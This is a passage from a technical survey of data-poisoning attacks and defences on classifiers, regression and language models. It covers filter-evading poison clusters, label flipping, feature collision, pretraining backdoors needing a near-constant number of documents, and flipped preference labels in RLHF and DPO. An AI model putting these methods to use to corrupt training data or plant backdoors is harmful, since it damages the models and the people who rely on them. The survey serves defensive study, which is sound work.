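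Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the difference to the large number of irrelevant words. These help an attacker because they increase the distance that a sphere filter must allow. Suppose there are 10,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary record lies about 100 from its centroid, because the many small deviations add up, so a sphere that keeps ordinary records must have a radius of about 100. An attacker can place a point that far away in a single direction, along which ordinary records deviate by only about 1. The slab filter blocks only one such direction.

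When the defender instead estimated the centroids from the poisoned data, as a real defender must, 30% poison raised test error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. The poisoned points shifted a centroid towards them, which rotated the slab until it included points that the original filter would have rejected. At 5% poison or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both datasets, because so few points cannot move the centroids far.

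### Three attacks that pass five filters

A year later, Koh and colleagues tested whether more varied filters would protect defenders better. Besides the sphere and slab filters, they tried three others. One discards records with a high loss under a model trained on all the data, another discards records far from their five nearest neighbours, and the third finds the main directions in which the data vary and discards records far from the space those directions span. Each filter removed 5% of each class, and the attacker could add 3% poison. Because the attacker might not know which filter the defender would choose, Koh and colleagues scored each attack by the damage it did against the most effective of the five.

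Their attacks place the poison in tight clusters. A nearest-neighbour filter cannot flag a strange record that has five near-copies beside it. Fitting one point in a cluster also fits the others, so the model is more likely to fit the poison and the loss filter is less likely to remove it.

An attacker can cluster the poisoned points without weakening the attack when the defender trains a support vector machine or logistic regression. Koh and colleagues proved that if a fixed filter leaves a convex feasible set for each class, any model that some poisoning set can produce can also be produced with two distinct points, one per class, repeated as often as necessary. With the hinge loss, for example, a badly fitted record pulls the parameters in the direction $yx$, so several such records of one class have the same total pull as the same number of copies of their average. If the feasible set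 is convex, the average passes the filter too. The attacker can add a little noise to each copy to get past a defender who removes exact duplicates.

All three of their attacks look for such clusters, in different ways.

The influence attack moves the poisoned points in small steps along the gradient of the test loss, which it computes by implicit differentiation. If a point leaves the feasible set, the attack moves it back to the nearest allowed position. The attack is slow because every step requires retraining the model and doing a calculation with the Hessian.

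The KKT attack, named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions for an optimum, first chooses the parameters that the attacker wants the defender to learn. Koh and colleagues call these decoy parameters. They found candidates by training on the clean set plus copies of selected test records with flipped labels, which tends to produce a model that fits the clean data fairly well but has a high test error. The attack then looks for two points, $x_+$ and $x_-$, that would make training stop at the decoy. Training stops where the gradient is zero, so their pull must cancel that of the clean data:

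$$g_c + \varepsilon_+\nabla\ell(\theta_{\text{decoy}};x_+,1) + \varepsilon_-\nabla\ell(\theta_{\text{decoy}};x_-,-1) = 0$$

Here $g_c$ is the average gradient on the clean set at the decoy parameters, and $\varepsilon_+$ and $\varepsilon_-$ are the shares of the budget given to each class. Regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, adds one more term. For a support vector machine and a fixed split of the budget, finding the pair that comes closest to satisfying this equation is a convex problem, which standard software solves quickly. The attacker tries several splits and decoys and keeps the best result.

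The min-max attack is the online selection algorithm restricted to points that have a low loss under the decoy parameters. This restriction prevents the failure in the late-payments example. If the decoy is an estimate of 5.67 and the limit on squared error is 12, the record at 9 qualifies because its error is about 11, while the record at 1 is excluded because its error is about 22. The program then picks the 9 twice, which moves the estimate to 5.67.

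Koh and colleagues compared the attacks on support vector machines trained on IMDB and on Enron, a set of 4,137 emails labelled as spam or legitimate. Without poisoning, test error was 3% on Enron and 12% on IMDB.

| Attack, with 3% poison | Test error on Enron | Test error on IMDB | Time to reach 17% on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
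| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

On Enron, 3% is about 124 emails. Without the decoy rule, the min-max attack reached only 10% error, because the loss filter removed most of its points. When the influence attack updated its estimate of the filters after each step, it reached a little over 20% error, slightly more than the table shows. The influence attack raised error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% and had hardly any effect on MNIST-1-7, which agrees with the earlier certificates for small budgets.

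The IMDB error of 29% is higher than the 23% that Steinhardt and colleagues reported, but both the attacks and the defenses differed. Steinhardt and colleagues set their filters to discard about 30% of the clean data and used the true centroids, while the filters of Koh and colleagues discarded 5% and learned from poisoned data.

These attackers knew almost everything, including the test set. Koh and colleagues then changed the defender's training without telling the attacker. When the defender trained with a single pass through the data or used the logistic loss, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter reduced the damage substantially. Stronger regularisation generally made the attacks more damaging when the defender used the sphere filter, because it left the model less able to fit both the poison and the clean data.

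All five filters were automatic. The poisoned emails were lists of word counts that need not correspond to any sentence, so a person who read them might well have noticed something wrong. Human review offers little protection, though, when a dataset is too large for anyone to read.

### Steering training towards a chosen model

Some attackers want to produce a particular model, perhaps one that misclassifies a single group of people, rather than cause a high average error. The KKT attack can target such a model, but it uses only two distinct points, and the attacker must know the budget in advance. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* describes a method without either restriction.

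The attacker first chooses target parameters $\theta_p$. In each round, the program trains a model $\theta_t$ on the clean set and the poison so far, then adds the point on which this model does worst compared with the target:

$$(x^*, y^*) = \arg\max_{x,y}\big[\ell(\theta_t;x,y) - \ell(\theta_p;x,y)\big]$$

The next model has to behave more like the target to reduce the loss on that point. The program stops once the largest remaining difference is small enough. The online selection algorithm selects points with a high loss under the current model, whereas this program also requires the target to fit them well.

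The paper proves that, for convex losses with suitable regularisation, an attacker can make the trained model converge to any target model that some training set could produce. After $T$ added points, the largest loss difference between the trained model and the target is at most of order $\log T / T$. Convergence is faster when the target already has a low loss on the clean data, so modest targets are easier to reach than extreme ones.

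The paper also gives a minimum number of points that any additive attack would need. Let $L$ be the total loss on the clean set and $\theta$ any rival model. Leaving out regularisation, the minimum is

$$|D_p| \ge \frac{L(\theta_p; D_c) - L(\theta; D_c)}{\max_{x,y}\,[\ell(\theta;x,y) - \ell(\theta_p;x,y)]}$$

The numerator is the rival's advantage on the clean data, and the denominator is the most that one added point can offset. If the rival's total loss on the clean data is 200 lower than the target's, and each added point can close that gap by at most 4, the attacker needs at least 50 points.

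The main test used Adult, a dataset of US census records used to predict whether a person has a high income. The attacker chose a group of low-income people whom the clean model classified perfectly and aimed for a model that misclassified all of them. Against a support vector machine trained on 15,682 records, the method reduced accuracy on the group to 0.5% by adding 1,866 points. The KKT attack reduced it to 15.4% with the same number of points. The calculated minimum for any attack to produce much the same model was 1,667 points.

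The difference was larger with logistic regression. On another group, accuracy fell to 0.5% under the new method but stayed at 95.8% under the KKT attack, whose optimisation problem is no longer convex with the logistic loss.

The budgets were large even though the defender used no filter. The 1,866 points equal about 12% of the clean set. On MNIST-1-7, the method needed 1,737 points, or 13%, to reach a model with a test error of about 5%, while the calculated minimum was 874. A filter would restrict the attacker further and probably increase these numbers, but the experiments did not include one.

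### Stealthy points in regression

The attacks of Koh and colleagues had to satisfy the filters' rules exactly. More recent work on regression treats the risk of detection as a cost that the attacker can trade against damage. In their 2026 study, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues have the attacker maximise

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}} - (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{R}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the poisoned model's error on a validation set and $\mathcal{R}$ is the detection risk. At $\alpha = 1$ the attacker cares only about damage, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ almost only about stealth. To measure the risk, they take the model trained on clean data and shift its predictions up and down by one standard deviation of its errors. The risk is the product of the poison's losses under the two shifted models, so it is small for points near the edge of the normal range, where they can still pull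 the model without standing out. The researchers also rescale the two terms, because otherwise one of them dominates and the points jump abruptly from harmless to obvious.

They tested linear regression on four datasets, covering loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and household appliance energy use. The defences they tried included TRIM, which repeatedly keeps the records that the model fits best and retrains on them; the Huber loss, which reduces the influence of records with large errors; and SEVER, which removes records whose gradients look unusual.

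Against the stealthiest attacks, most defences made the model less accurate than having no defence. Even when the attacker made no attempt to avoid detection, some defences helped only while the poison made up less than about 15% of the training set. TRIM, for example, can fail because it assumes that poisoned records have larger errors than clean ones. A large enough block of poison pulls the model towards itself until the clean records have the larger errors, and TRIM then discards good data and keeps the poison. In a synthetic example, this began at about 24% poison, even though TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned records.

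In the same study, stealthier attacks, which have a lower $\alpha$, did less damage to an undefended model. So even if a defence increases the error under a stealthy attack, that error may still be smaller than an undefended model's error under an aggressive attack. The defender doesn't know which attack to expect when deciding whether to use the defence.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, a defence that estimates how uncertain each prediction is and discards records that fall too far outside the expected range. Poison that conflicts with the clean data increases the estimated uncertainty and widens the range, so the defence discards fewer good records as the amount of poison grows. BayesClean did better than most alternatives once poison exceeded about 20% to 30% of the training set, and it doesn't need to know that share in advance. The tests did not include poison designed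 specifically against BayesClean, the kind of attack that defeated the earlier filters.

### A near-constant number of documents

Researchers usually state the budgets for attacks on classifiers and regression models as percentages of the training set, which makes sense for indiscriminate attacks. Adding two records with a value of 9 to a set of ten late-payment records moves the average by 0.67, but adding them to a set of a thousand moves it by only 0.008. Researchers long assumed that the percentage also mattered for large language models, whose training sets are so big that even 0.1% would be an enormous amount of text.

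Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption for backdoors in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They added malicious documents to the text used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. Their models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and their training sets from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Larger models were trained on more text, in line with a common rule for using computing power efficiently.

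The number of poisoned documents needed for a successful backdoor stayed nearly constant, even though the largest training set was about 43 times the size of the smallest. The share of poisoned documents needed therefore fell by roughly the same factor. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues varied the ratio of poisoned to clean data and placed the poisoned documents at non-random points in training. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset.

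The attacker's goal probably explains much of the difference from the late-payments example. An indiscriminate attacker has to outweigh the effect of clean records, and a larger dataset has more of them. A backdoor depends on a trigger that ordinary text rarely or never contains, so extra clean text provides few examples that contradict the backdoor. If so, the result would not apply to an attacker who wants to make a language model worse at everything.

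The finding means that scale protects against backdoors less than it seemed to. Doubling the training set doesn't double the number of documents an attacker must plant, and the larger set may draw on more sources where an attacker could plant them. The largest model Souly and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to bigger models is an extrapolation, though the number of documents needed showed little sign of rising over the range they tested.

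## What can an attacker do by flipping labels?

A label flipper leaves the feature vectors alone, so the whole attack is a choice of which labels to change. With $n$ binary labels and exactly $k$ flips, the number of possible choices is

$$\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}$$

An attacker can choose which ten labels to flip among 1,000 records in about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, 2024). A computer that trained and tested a million models per second would need about eight billion years to try them all.

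Attackers therefore settle for a good set of labels to flip instead of the best one. Some programs add one flip at a time. Others treat the labels as continuous values so they can use gradients and standard solvers, then round the result to whole flips.

### Greedy search

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes an attack on a linear classifier that chooses which labels to flip one at a time. The program flips one label, trains the classifier, measures its loss on a separate validation set and restores the label. After trying every record, it permanently flips the label that raised the loss most, then repeats the process on the remaining records. Flipping 20 labels out of 100 requires training 100 + 99 + … + 81 = 1,810 models, whereas testing every possible set of 20 would require about $5 \times 10^{20}$.

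In tests with 100 training records per dataset, flipping 20 labels multiplied the average test error by 2.8 on breast cancer records, 6.0 on handwritten ones and sevens, and 4.5 on spam. The computation required grows quickly with the size of the training set, because the program has to train a new model for every candidate flip.

A greedy program can also miss flips that only work together. Suppose the bank's software gives each applicant the majority label of the three most similar past applications, and for one applicant all three are refusals. Flipping one leaves a two-to-one majority for refusal, so the applicant is still refused. Flipping two would get the applicant approved, but a program that tests flips one at a time may never make the first, because that flip alone doesn't change the decision.

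### Attacks on support vector machines

*Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022; first published in a journal in 2015) compares four ways of choosing which labels to flip. Two of them revise attacks that members of the group published in 2011 and 2012. The attacker knows the whole training set and may flip up to $k$ labels. To estimate the damage, the attacker measures the poisoned model's loss on the training records with their original labels.

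The 2012 attack is called alfa. Let $f_0$ be the classifier that the learner would get from the clean labels and $f$ the one it gets from the altered labels. The attack looks for altered labels that $f$ fits much better than $f_0$ does, since training on such labels draws the learner away from $f_0$. Each record has a weight $q_i$, which is 0 if its label stays and 1 if it flips. With labels of +1 and −1 and $\ell$ as the hinge loss, the attack minimises

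$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-q_i)\big(\ell(f;x_i,y_i)-\ell(f_0;x_i,y_i)\big) + q_i\big(\ell(f;x_i,-y_i)-\ell(f_0;x_i,-y_i)\big)\Big]$$

over both the weights and $f$, with $\sum_i q_i \le k$. Here $w$ contains the parameters of $f$, and $C$ sets the importance of the losses relative to the penalty on large parameters. Suppose $f_0$ gives a record labelled +1 a score of 2, and $f$ gives it −0.5. Keeping the label contributes $1.5 - 0 = 1.5$ to the sum, while flipping it contributes $0.5 - 3 = -2.5$, so this record is a good candidate.

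The search is combinatorial only because each $q_i$ must be 0 or 1. The program instead treats each $q_i$ as a weight that can take any value between 0 and 1, and alternates between two easy problems. With the weights fixed, it trains $f$ on two copies of every record, one with the original label, weighted by $1-q_i$, and one with the flipped label, weighted by $q_i$. With $f$ fixed, it updates the weights by linear programming, which gives the budget to the records where a flip lowers the sum most. When the weights stop changing, the program flips the labels of the $k$ records with the largest weights.

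A variant called alfa-cr lets labels move gradually from +1 towards −1. It calculates how the trained boundary responds to a small change in each label, moves the labels in the direction that increases the loss, and periodically flips the labels that have moved furthest.

The attack from 2011, alfa-tilt, instead tries many random sets of flips and keeps the one that rotates the boundary most. It favours records that the clean model classifies confidently, because mislabelling them shifts the boundary strongly. The fourth attack, correlated clusters, starts from single flips, grows them into sets and scores each set as a whole. It can therefore build on combinations that a purely greedy program would discard, but it takes much longer to run.

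Xiao and colleagues compared these four attacks with three simpler strategies: flipping labels at random, flipping those nearest the decision boundary, and flipping those furthest from it. They used 500 training records from each of five public datasets. With 20% of the labels flipped, the four attacks raised test error to almost 50%, the error rate of random guessing between two equally common classes. The simpler strategies raised it barely to 30%.

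Curved boundaries did not protect against label flipping. On a synthetic dataset where a parabola separates the classes, flipping 20 of the 200 labels raised the test error of a machine with a curved boundary from 2.5% to 21.75%. Theorists had earlier recommended bounded kernels, a family of functions for drawing curved boundaries, because they limit the influence of records with extreme features. That limit doesn't stop label flipping, which doesn't rely on extreme features, and flipped labels may even distort a flexible boundary more easily.

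### Why random flips do less harm

Random flips tend to cancel out. In the earlier one-feature example, the bank's boundary lies at 2, midway between the mean scores of 100 approved applications (0) and 100 refused ones (4). Suppose someone flips five labels in each class at random. On average, the approved mean rises to 0.2 and the refused mean falls to 3.8, so the boundary stays at 2. Relabelling the ten lowest-scoring refused applications as approved, by contrast, moved it to 2.20.

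Most of that effect comes from flipping labels in a single direction. Relabelling ten randomly chosen refused records as approved would move the boundary to about 2.18. For this simple classifier, the attacker's choice of records hardly matters as long as every flip is from refused to approved.

With more flexible classifiers, it also matters which part of the data the flipped labels are in. If 20% of labels flip at random, about 80% of the labels in any part of the data are still right, and a learner that follows the local majority makes few extra mistakes. But an attacker who concentrates the flips needs to change just over half of the labels in a region to make the wrong label the majority there, so flipping 20% of all labels is enough to control the learner's predictions in regions holding nearly 40% of the data. Support vector machines can do even worse than this, because flips in one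 place also move the boundary elsewhere.

### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies a record through a series of questions, such as whether an applicant's income is above some threshold, that ends at a leaf with a label. The training program picks each question, or split, to separate the classes as cleanly as possible, then divides the records and repeats this on each part. The tree's predictions do not change smoothly with the training labels, so attacks based on gradients don't work.

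Greedy search works but is slow. Calzavara and colleagues calculate that flipping 500 labels among 5,000 could require training about 2.5 million trees. Their attack, Timber, makes the same flips as the greedy search but saves time by retraining only part of each tree. One flip among thousands of records rarely changes a tree's first split, but it is more likely to change a lower split, which rests on fewer records. For example, if the first split to change sorts 400 of 1,000 records, Timber rebuilds the tree only from that split down.

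The quality of a split depends only on how many records of each class fall on either side, so a flip can affect a given split in at most four ways, depending on the record's class and side. Timber uses this to find where a flip first changes the tree. In one of the paper's examples, the best split has an information gain of 0.16, a measure of how well it separates the classes. Flipping a positive record on the left lowers the gain to 0.05, and flipping a negative one there raises it to 0.44. Timber compares these values with the gains of rival splits and marks the records whose flips would leave the best split in place.

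A faster variant first tests the records that need the least computation, and ends each round at the first flip that reduces accuracy. On the largest dataset, Musk2, ordinary greedy search did not finish within ten hours. Timber took 1 hour 41 minutes, and the faster variant took 29 minutes.

Calzavara and colleagues attacked random forests, which combine the votes of several trees, on four public datasets. The attacker knew the training data and settings and could flip between 1% and 10% of the training labels, all from the positive class. The table gives the results of their attack, Timber, with 10% of the labels flipped. The F1 score combines the share of positive records that the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

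| Dataset | Records | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned | F1, clean | F1, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 6,598 | 96% | 88% | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Wine | 6,497 | 99% | 86% | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 94% | 81% | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Breast Cancer | 569 | 96% | 71% | 0.97 | 0.72 |

The modest loss of accuracy on Musk2 understates the damage. Only about 15% of its records are positive, so a model that labelled every record negative would be right 85% of the time. Accuracy of 88% with an F1 score of 0.39 implies that the poisoned forest finds only about a quarter of the positive records. A budget of 10% of the training set is also larger than it sounds, because it equals about two-thirds of the positive labels.

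The results also show that greedy search falls short of the best attack. On Musk2, the faster variant lowered the F1 score further, to 0.34, even though it examines fewer options. The stronger of two attacks that make no use of how trees work lowered it to 0.49. Calzavara and colleagues left random flips out of their results because random flips did so poorly at these budgets.

### Flipped preferences between model answers

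Developers of language models often train on comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two answers and labels one answer as better. Flipping the label swaps the winner and the loser without changing the prompt or either answer, so a filter that checks only the text can't detect the flip.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. For a prompt $x$ with answers $y$ and $z$, the standard formula for the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ is

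$$\Pr[y \text{ preferred}] = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,z)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where $r$ is the reward. If the better answer scores 2 points higher, the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. Flipping the label raises the loss to 2.13, and training then narrows or reverses the gap between the scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the same comparisons without a separate reward model.

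*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) studies how few flips an attacker needs to produce a given reward model. The attacker is an annotator who can set labels but cannot edit the text. The paper assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $p$ features, which the language model computes from the text. Each comparison is then an ordinary record with a binary label. Its feature vector $d_i$ is the difference between the features of the two answers, and its label $\theta_i$ is 1 if the first answer won and 0 if the second did.

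Training on these records is logistic regression. At the minimum of the loss, the weights $r$ satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i\big(\sigma(r\cdot d_i) - \theta_i\big) = 0$$

The labels affect this equation only through the sum $\sum_i \theta_i d_i$, which has $p$ components. Any two sets of labels with the same sum lead to the same reward model, and when there are many more comparisons than features, a great many sets share each sum. Given an attack that changes the labels to $\theta^A$, the attacker can look for the cheapest equivalent change $\zeta$:

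$$\min_{\zeta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\zeta_i| \quad \text{where} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \zeta_i d_i = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\theta^A_i - \theta_i)\, d_i, \qquad 0 \le \theta_i + \zeta_i \le 1$$

This is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. Suppose length is the only feature and the attacker wants the model to reward longer answers. In three comparisons the winner was 100 words shorter than the loser, and in a fourth it was 300 words shorter. Flipping the fourth alone has the same effect on the reward model as flipping the first three, so the attacker needs one flip instead of three. Kusaka and colleagues also derive a minimum number of flips for any equivalent attack, which in this example is one.

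The solution may include half a flip, which is possible only when several annotators label the same comparison. The program rounds to whole flips, so the resulting reward model differs slightly from the intended one. In tests on synthetic data, the method began to save flips once there were about five times as many comparisons as features.

In their main experiment, Kusaka and colleagues started from RLHFPoison, an existing attack that makes a model's answers longer by flipping selected preference labels, in this case 5% of the training set. They used their method to find a smaller set of flips, trained three language models by DPO on each version of the data, and compared the lengths of the models' answers with those from models trained on the original labels.

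| Preference data | Model | Flips saved | Extra length, original attack | Extra length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7b | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13b | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7b | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13b | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

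Flipping one label in twenty more than doubled the length of both Llama models' answers on HH-RLHF. The savings follow the theory. On both HH-RLHF (160,800 comparisons) and PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907), the method saved the most for Phi-3.5-mini, which has the fewest features. It saved nothing on a third dataset, where only about 3,056 comparisons remained for training after the researchers set aside a fifth for testing. Even the smallest model had slightly more features than comparisons there, at 3,072.

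On HH-RLHF, the attack with fewer flips lengthened answers less than the original attack did for every model. With Phi-3.5-mini, 30% fewer flips produced about half the effect. The theory assumes fixed features, but DPO trained the entire model, so the two sets of labels were no longer strictly equivalent. The averages for the Llama models under the original attack also have large standard errors. Judging the method fully would require knowing how much RLHFPoison lengthens answers when it flips only 3.5% of the labels.

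Length is a convenient target because it is easy to measure. An attacker might find it easier or harder to weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests. Kusaka and colleagues cite earlier experiments by other groups in which existing defences gave only limited protection against flipped preferences. Their own theory suggests that a reward model with more features is harder to attack when those features are fixed.

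### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

A flipped record's label often differs from those of its neighbours. Paudice and colleagues use this to repair labels before training. For each record, their defence finds the $k$ records with the most similar features (here $k$ counts neighbours, not flips). If the fraction of these neighbours with the most common label is at least $\eta$, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, the record receives that label, whatever its label was before.

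The defence works well against aggressive attacks, which tend to flip records far from the boundary, where almost all the neighbours belong to the other class. In the experiments with 100 training records and 20% of the labels flipped, it brought the error back to roughly its clean level on the breast cancer and spam data, and close to that level on the handwritten digits. On unpoisoned data, the defence raised the error slightly because it relabelled some genuine records. The defender needs a small set of trusted records to choose $k$.

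Genuine records are most at risk where the classes overlap, because most of a correctly labelled record's neighbours there may have a different label. Paudice and colleagues expect such mistakes to affect both classes about equally and so to do little harm. That is plausible when the two classes are similar in size and shape, but less so when one is rare.

Clustered flips are a more serious problem. Suppose the defender uses ten neighbours and a threshold of 0.5, and the attacker flips eleven records that are closer to each other than to anything else. The ten nearest neighbours of each flipped record then carry the same false label, so the defence corrects none of the eleven. A genuine record at the edge of the group may have six flipped neighbours out of ten, and the defence then gives it the false label too. Paudice and colleagues left attacks with coordinated points to future work.

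An attacker doesn't need a tight cluster if the flips cover most of one class. Timber flipped about two-thirds of the positive labels in Musk2, so when a positive record's neighbours were also positive, most of their labels would often be false. Even after Calzavara and colleagues tuned the nearest-neighbour defence to give it the best chance, it raised the F1 score on Musk2 only from 0.39 to 0.55, far below the 0.88 reached without poisoning. The defence recovered much more on Breast Cancer, from 0.72 to 0.94, where a single split can separate the classes almost perfectly.

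They also tested bagging, in which the defender trains many models on small subsets of the data and takes a majority vote, so each flip affects only some of the votes. Some versions come with certificates. Under Timber, bagging reached an F1 score of 0.50 on Musk2 and restored the full 0.97 on Breast Cancer. Averaged over the four datasets and both versions of the attack, F1 remained 0.17 below its clean level with relabelling and 0.16 below with bagging.

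### Training against simulated flips

A defender can also train a model to depend less on any small group of labels, without correcting the labels themselves. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) describes one such method, FLORAL, which flips labels during training.

FLORAL is built on a support vector machine, whose boundary is a weighted combination of training records. Record $i$ has a weight $\lambda_i$ between 0 and a cap $C$, and a record with zero weight has no influence. In each round, FLORAL flips the labels of a random half of the records with the largest weights. It then takes one gradient step on the altered data and adjusts the weights to keep them valid. The next round restores the original labels and chooses new flips, which keeps the model from fitting one particular set.

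If the data are already poisoned, some of the simulated flips restore true labels. Bal and colleagues estimate that FLORAL corrects 25–35% of the poisoned labels this way. They prove that training converges to a stable solution if it starts close enough to one and takes small enough steps.

The experiments compared FLORAL with an undefended support vector machine, nearest-neighbour relabelling and other methods on Moon, a synthetic set of two-dimensional points, and on IMDB film reviews. For the reviews, the support vector machines used features from RoBERTa, a language model, instead of word counts. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test data at the end of training.

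| Dataset | Labels flipped | No defence | Relabelling | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | none | 96.8% | 88.1% | 96.6% |
| Moon | 10% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| Moon | 20% | 77.1% | 77.1% | 86.5% |
| Moon | 25% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 76.8% |
| IMDB | none | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| IMDB | 10% | 90.4% | 90.1% | 90.4% |
| IMDB | 25% | 88.9% | 87.7% | 89.0% |
| IMDB | 40% | 85.8% | 70.6% | 86.4% |

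In these tests, relabelling lost almost nine points on clean Moon data and never beat having no defence on IMDB. With 40% of labels flipped, it lost 15 points, probably because many records had neighbours whose labels were mostly false.

FLORAL had a clear advantage on Moon but only a small one on IMDB. On IMDB, flipping 40% of the labels reduced the accuracy of RoBERTa's own classifier to 77.2%. Replacing that classifier with a plain support vector machine recovered most of the loss, and FLORAL added only half a percentage point more. The IMDB attack may also have been weak, because Bal and colleagues chose the flips for their influence on RoBERTa, and other flips might have hurt a support vector machine far more. The attacks designed by Xiao and colleagues brought support vector machines close to 50% error with half as many flips, although on different data.

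FLORAL's simulated attacker may not pick the most damaging flips either. It targets records that already have large weights, whereas the alfa-tilt attack tends to flip records with no weight, which lie well on the correct side of the boundary. Once flipped, such a record is far on the wrong side and usually gets the maximum weight. A record that the model already misclassifies also has a large weight, but flipping its label makes the label match the model's prediction, which may reduce the record's influence.

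FLORAL still helped despite the mismatch. Bal and colleagues report that it did better than other methods against the Moon attack, which flipped records far from the boundary, and against alfa, alfa-tilt and the greedy attack of Paudice and colleagues. They acknowledge that it may do less well against other attacks. An attacker who knows that the bank uses FLORAL could run the same training program and search for flips that still damage the model.

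## What can an attacker do by changing features?

An attacker who changes features may alter up to $k$ records and move each feature vector by at most $r$. Label flipping needs only the limit on $k$, because a binary label can change in only one way. Targeted feature attacks usually change less than 1% of the records, while indiscriminate feature attacks on deep networks usually change nearly all of them by amounts too small to see.

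### What counts as a small change

The limit $r$ is meant to keep every record's label true, as a clean-label attack requires. In a table of yes-or-no features, the limit may be a single flipped bit, as in the tests by Van and colleagues. In an image, each pixel value runs from 0 to 255, and researchers often allow every value to change by up to 8 levels, written as 8/255. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) say in *Unlearnable Examples* that people cannot see changes this small.

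In text, the natural limit on an attacker's changes is a few edited words. This limit keeps the label correct less reliably, because adding "not" to a film review can reverse its meaning. Words also cannot change by tiny amounts, so an attacker must search through substitutions or work with continuous values and round them, as Steinhardt and colleagues did with word counts.

Small changes do more damage when a record has many features. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 values. Suppose a linear model gives each value a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Moving every value by 8/255 in the direction that raises the score adds $3{,}072 \times 0.1 \times 8/255 \approx 9.6$ to it. With ten features, the same shift would add only 0.03.

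### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, described a targeted attack that can work with one correctly labelled image. The attacker picks a target image $t$, which the model should misclassify, and a base image $b$ from the class that the model should wrongly assign to it. The program then searches for a poisoned image that looks like the base to a person but resembles the target inside the network:

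$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the internal representation of an image, the list of numbers that the network's last layer uses to choose a class. The first term pulls the poison's representation towards the target's, and the second keeps the poison's pixels close to the base image's. A larger $\beta$ makes the poison look more natural.

A simplified case shows why both terms can be small at once. Suppose the representation were a single number, 0.1 times the sum of all 3,072 pixel values (each scaled from 0 to 1), and the target's number differed from the base's by 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best poison would close 99.7% of that gap while changing each pixel value by only about 4 levels out of 255. Real representations contain many numbers and are not linear, so the program approaches a solution in small gradient steps and pulls the image back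 towards the base after each one.

The attack works best on transfer learning, in which a developer takes an existing network and retrains only its last layer on new images. If the target is a fish and the base is a dog, the poison is correctly labeled "dog", but the network's representation of it is close to that of the fish. Retraining shifts the last layer's boundary to fit the poison, and the fish usually ends up on the dog side as well.

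Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a classifier for dogs and fish, trained on 900 images of each. They tried 1,099 different targets, adding one poisoned image each time, and the attack always succeeded. Test accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. The attack also succeeded every time when they limited the change in each pixel value to at most 2 levels.

The conditions strongly favoured the attacker, who knew the frozen network exactly. With 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, the last layer could always fit the poison along with everything else. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) says that feature collision is reliable when the attacker has the victim's network, but that differences between networks are an obstacle. Two images with nearly the same representation in one network may lie far apart in another.

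Retraining the whole network also weakens the attack. Shafahi and colleagues found that the early layers then adjust until the poison's representation moves back near those of other images in its class, while the target's stays where it was. To prevent this separation, they blended a faint copy of the target into each of 50 different base images. With the copy at 30% opacity, the attack caused a chosen bird to be classified as a dog in about 60% of trials. When the goal was to have airplanes classified as frogs, it succeeded on 53% of random targets and 70% of those that the clean model had classified least confidently.

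The attacker changed only fifty images, about 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. But a 30% overlay can change a pixel value by up to 76 levels, far beyond the usual limit of 8. The network also started from pretrained weights, which made it easier to attack than one trained from scratch.

### Gradient matching

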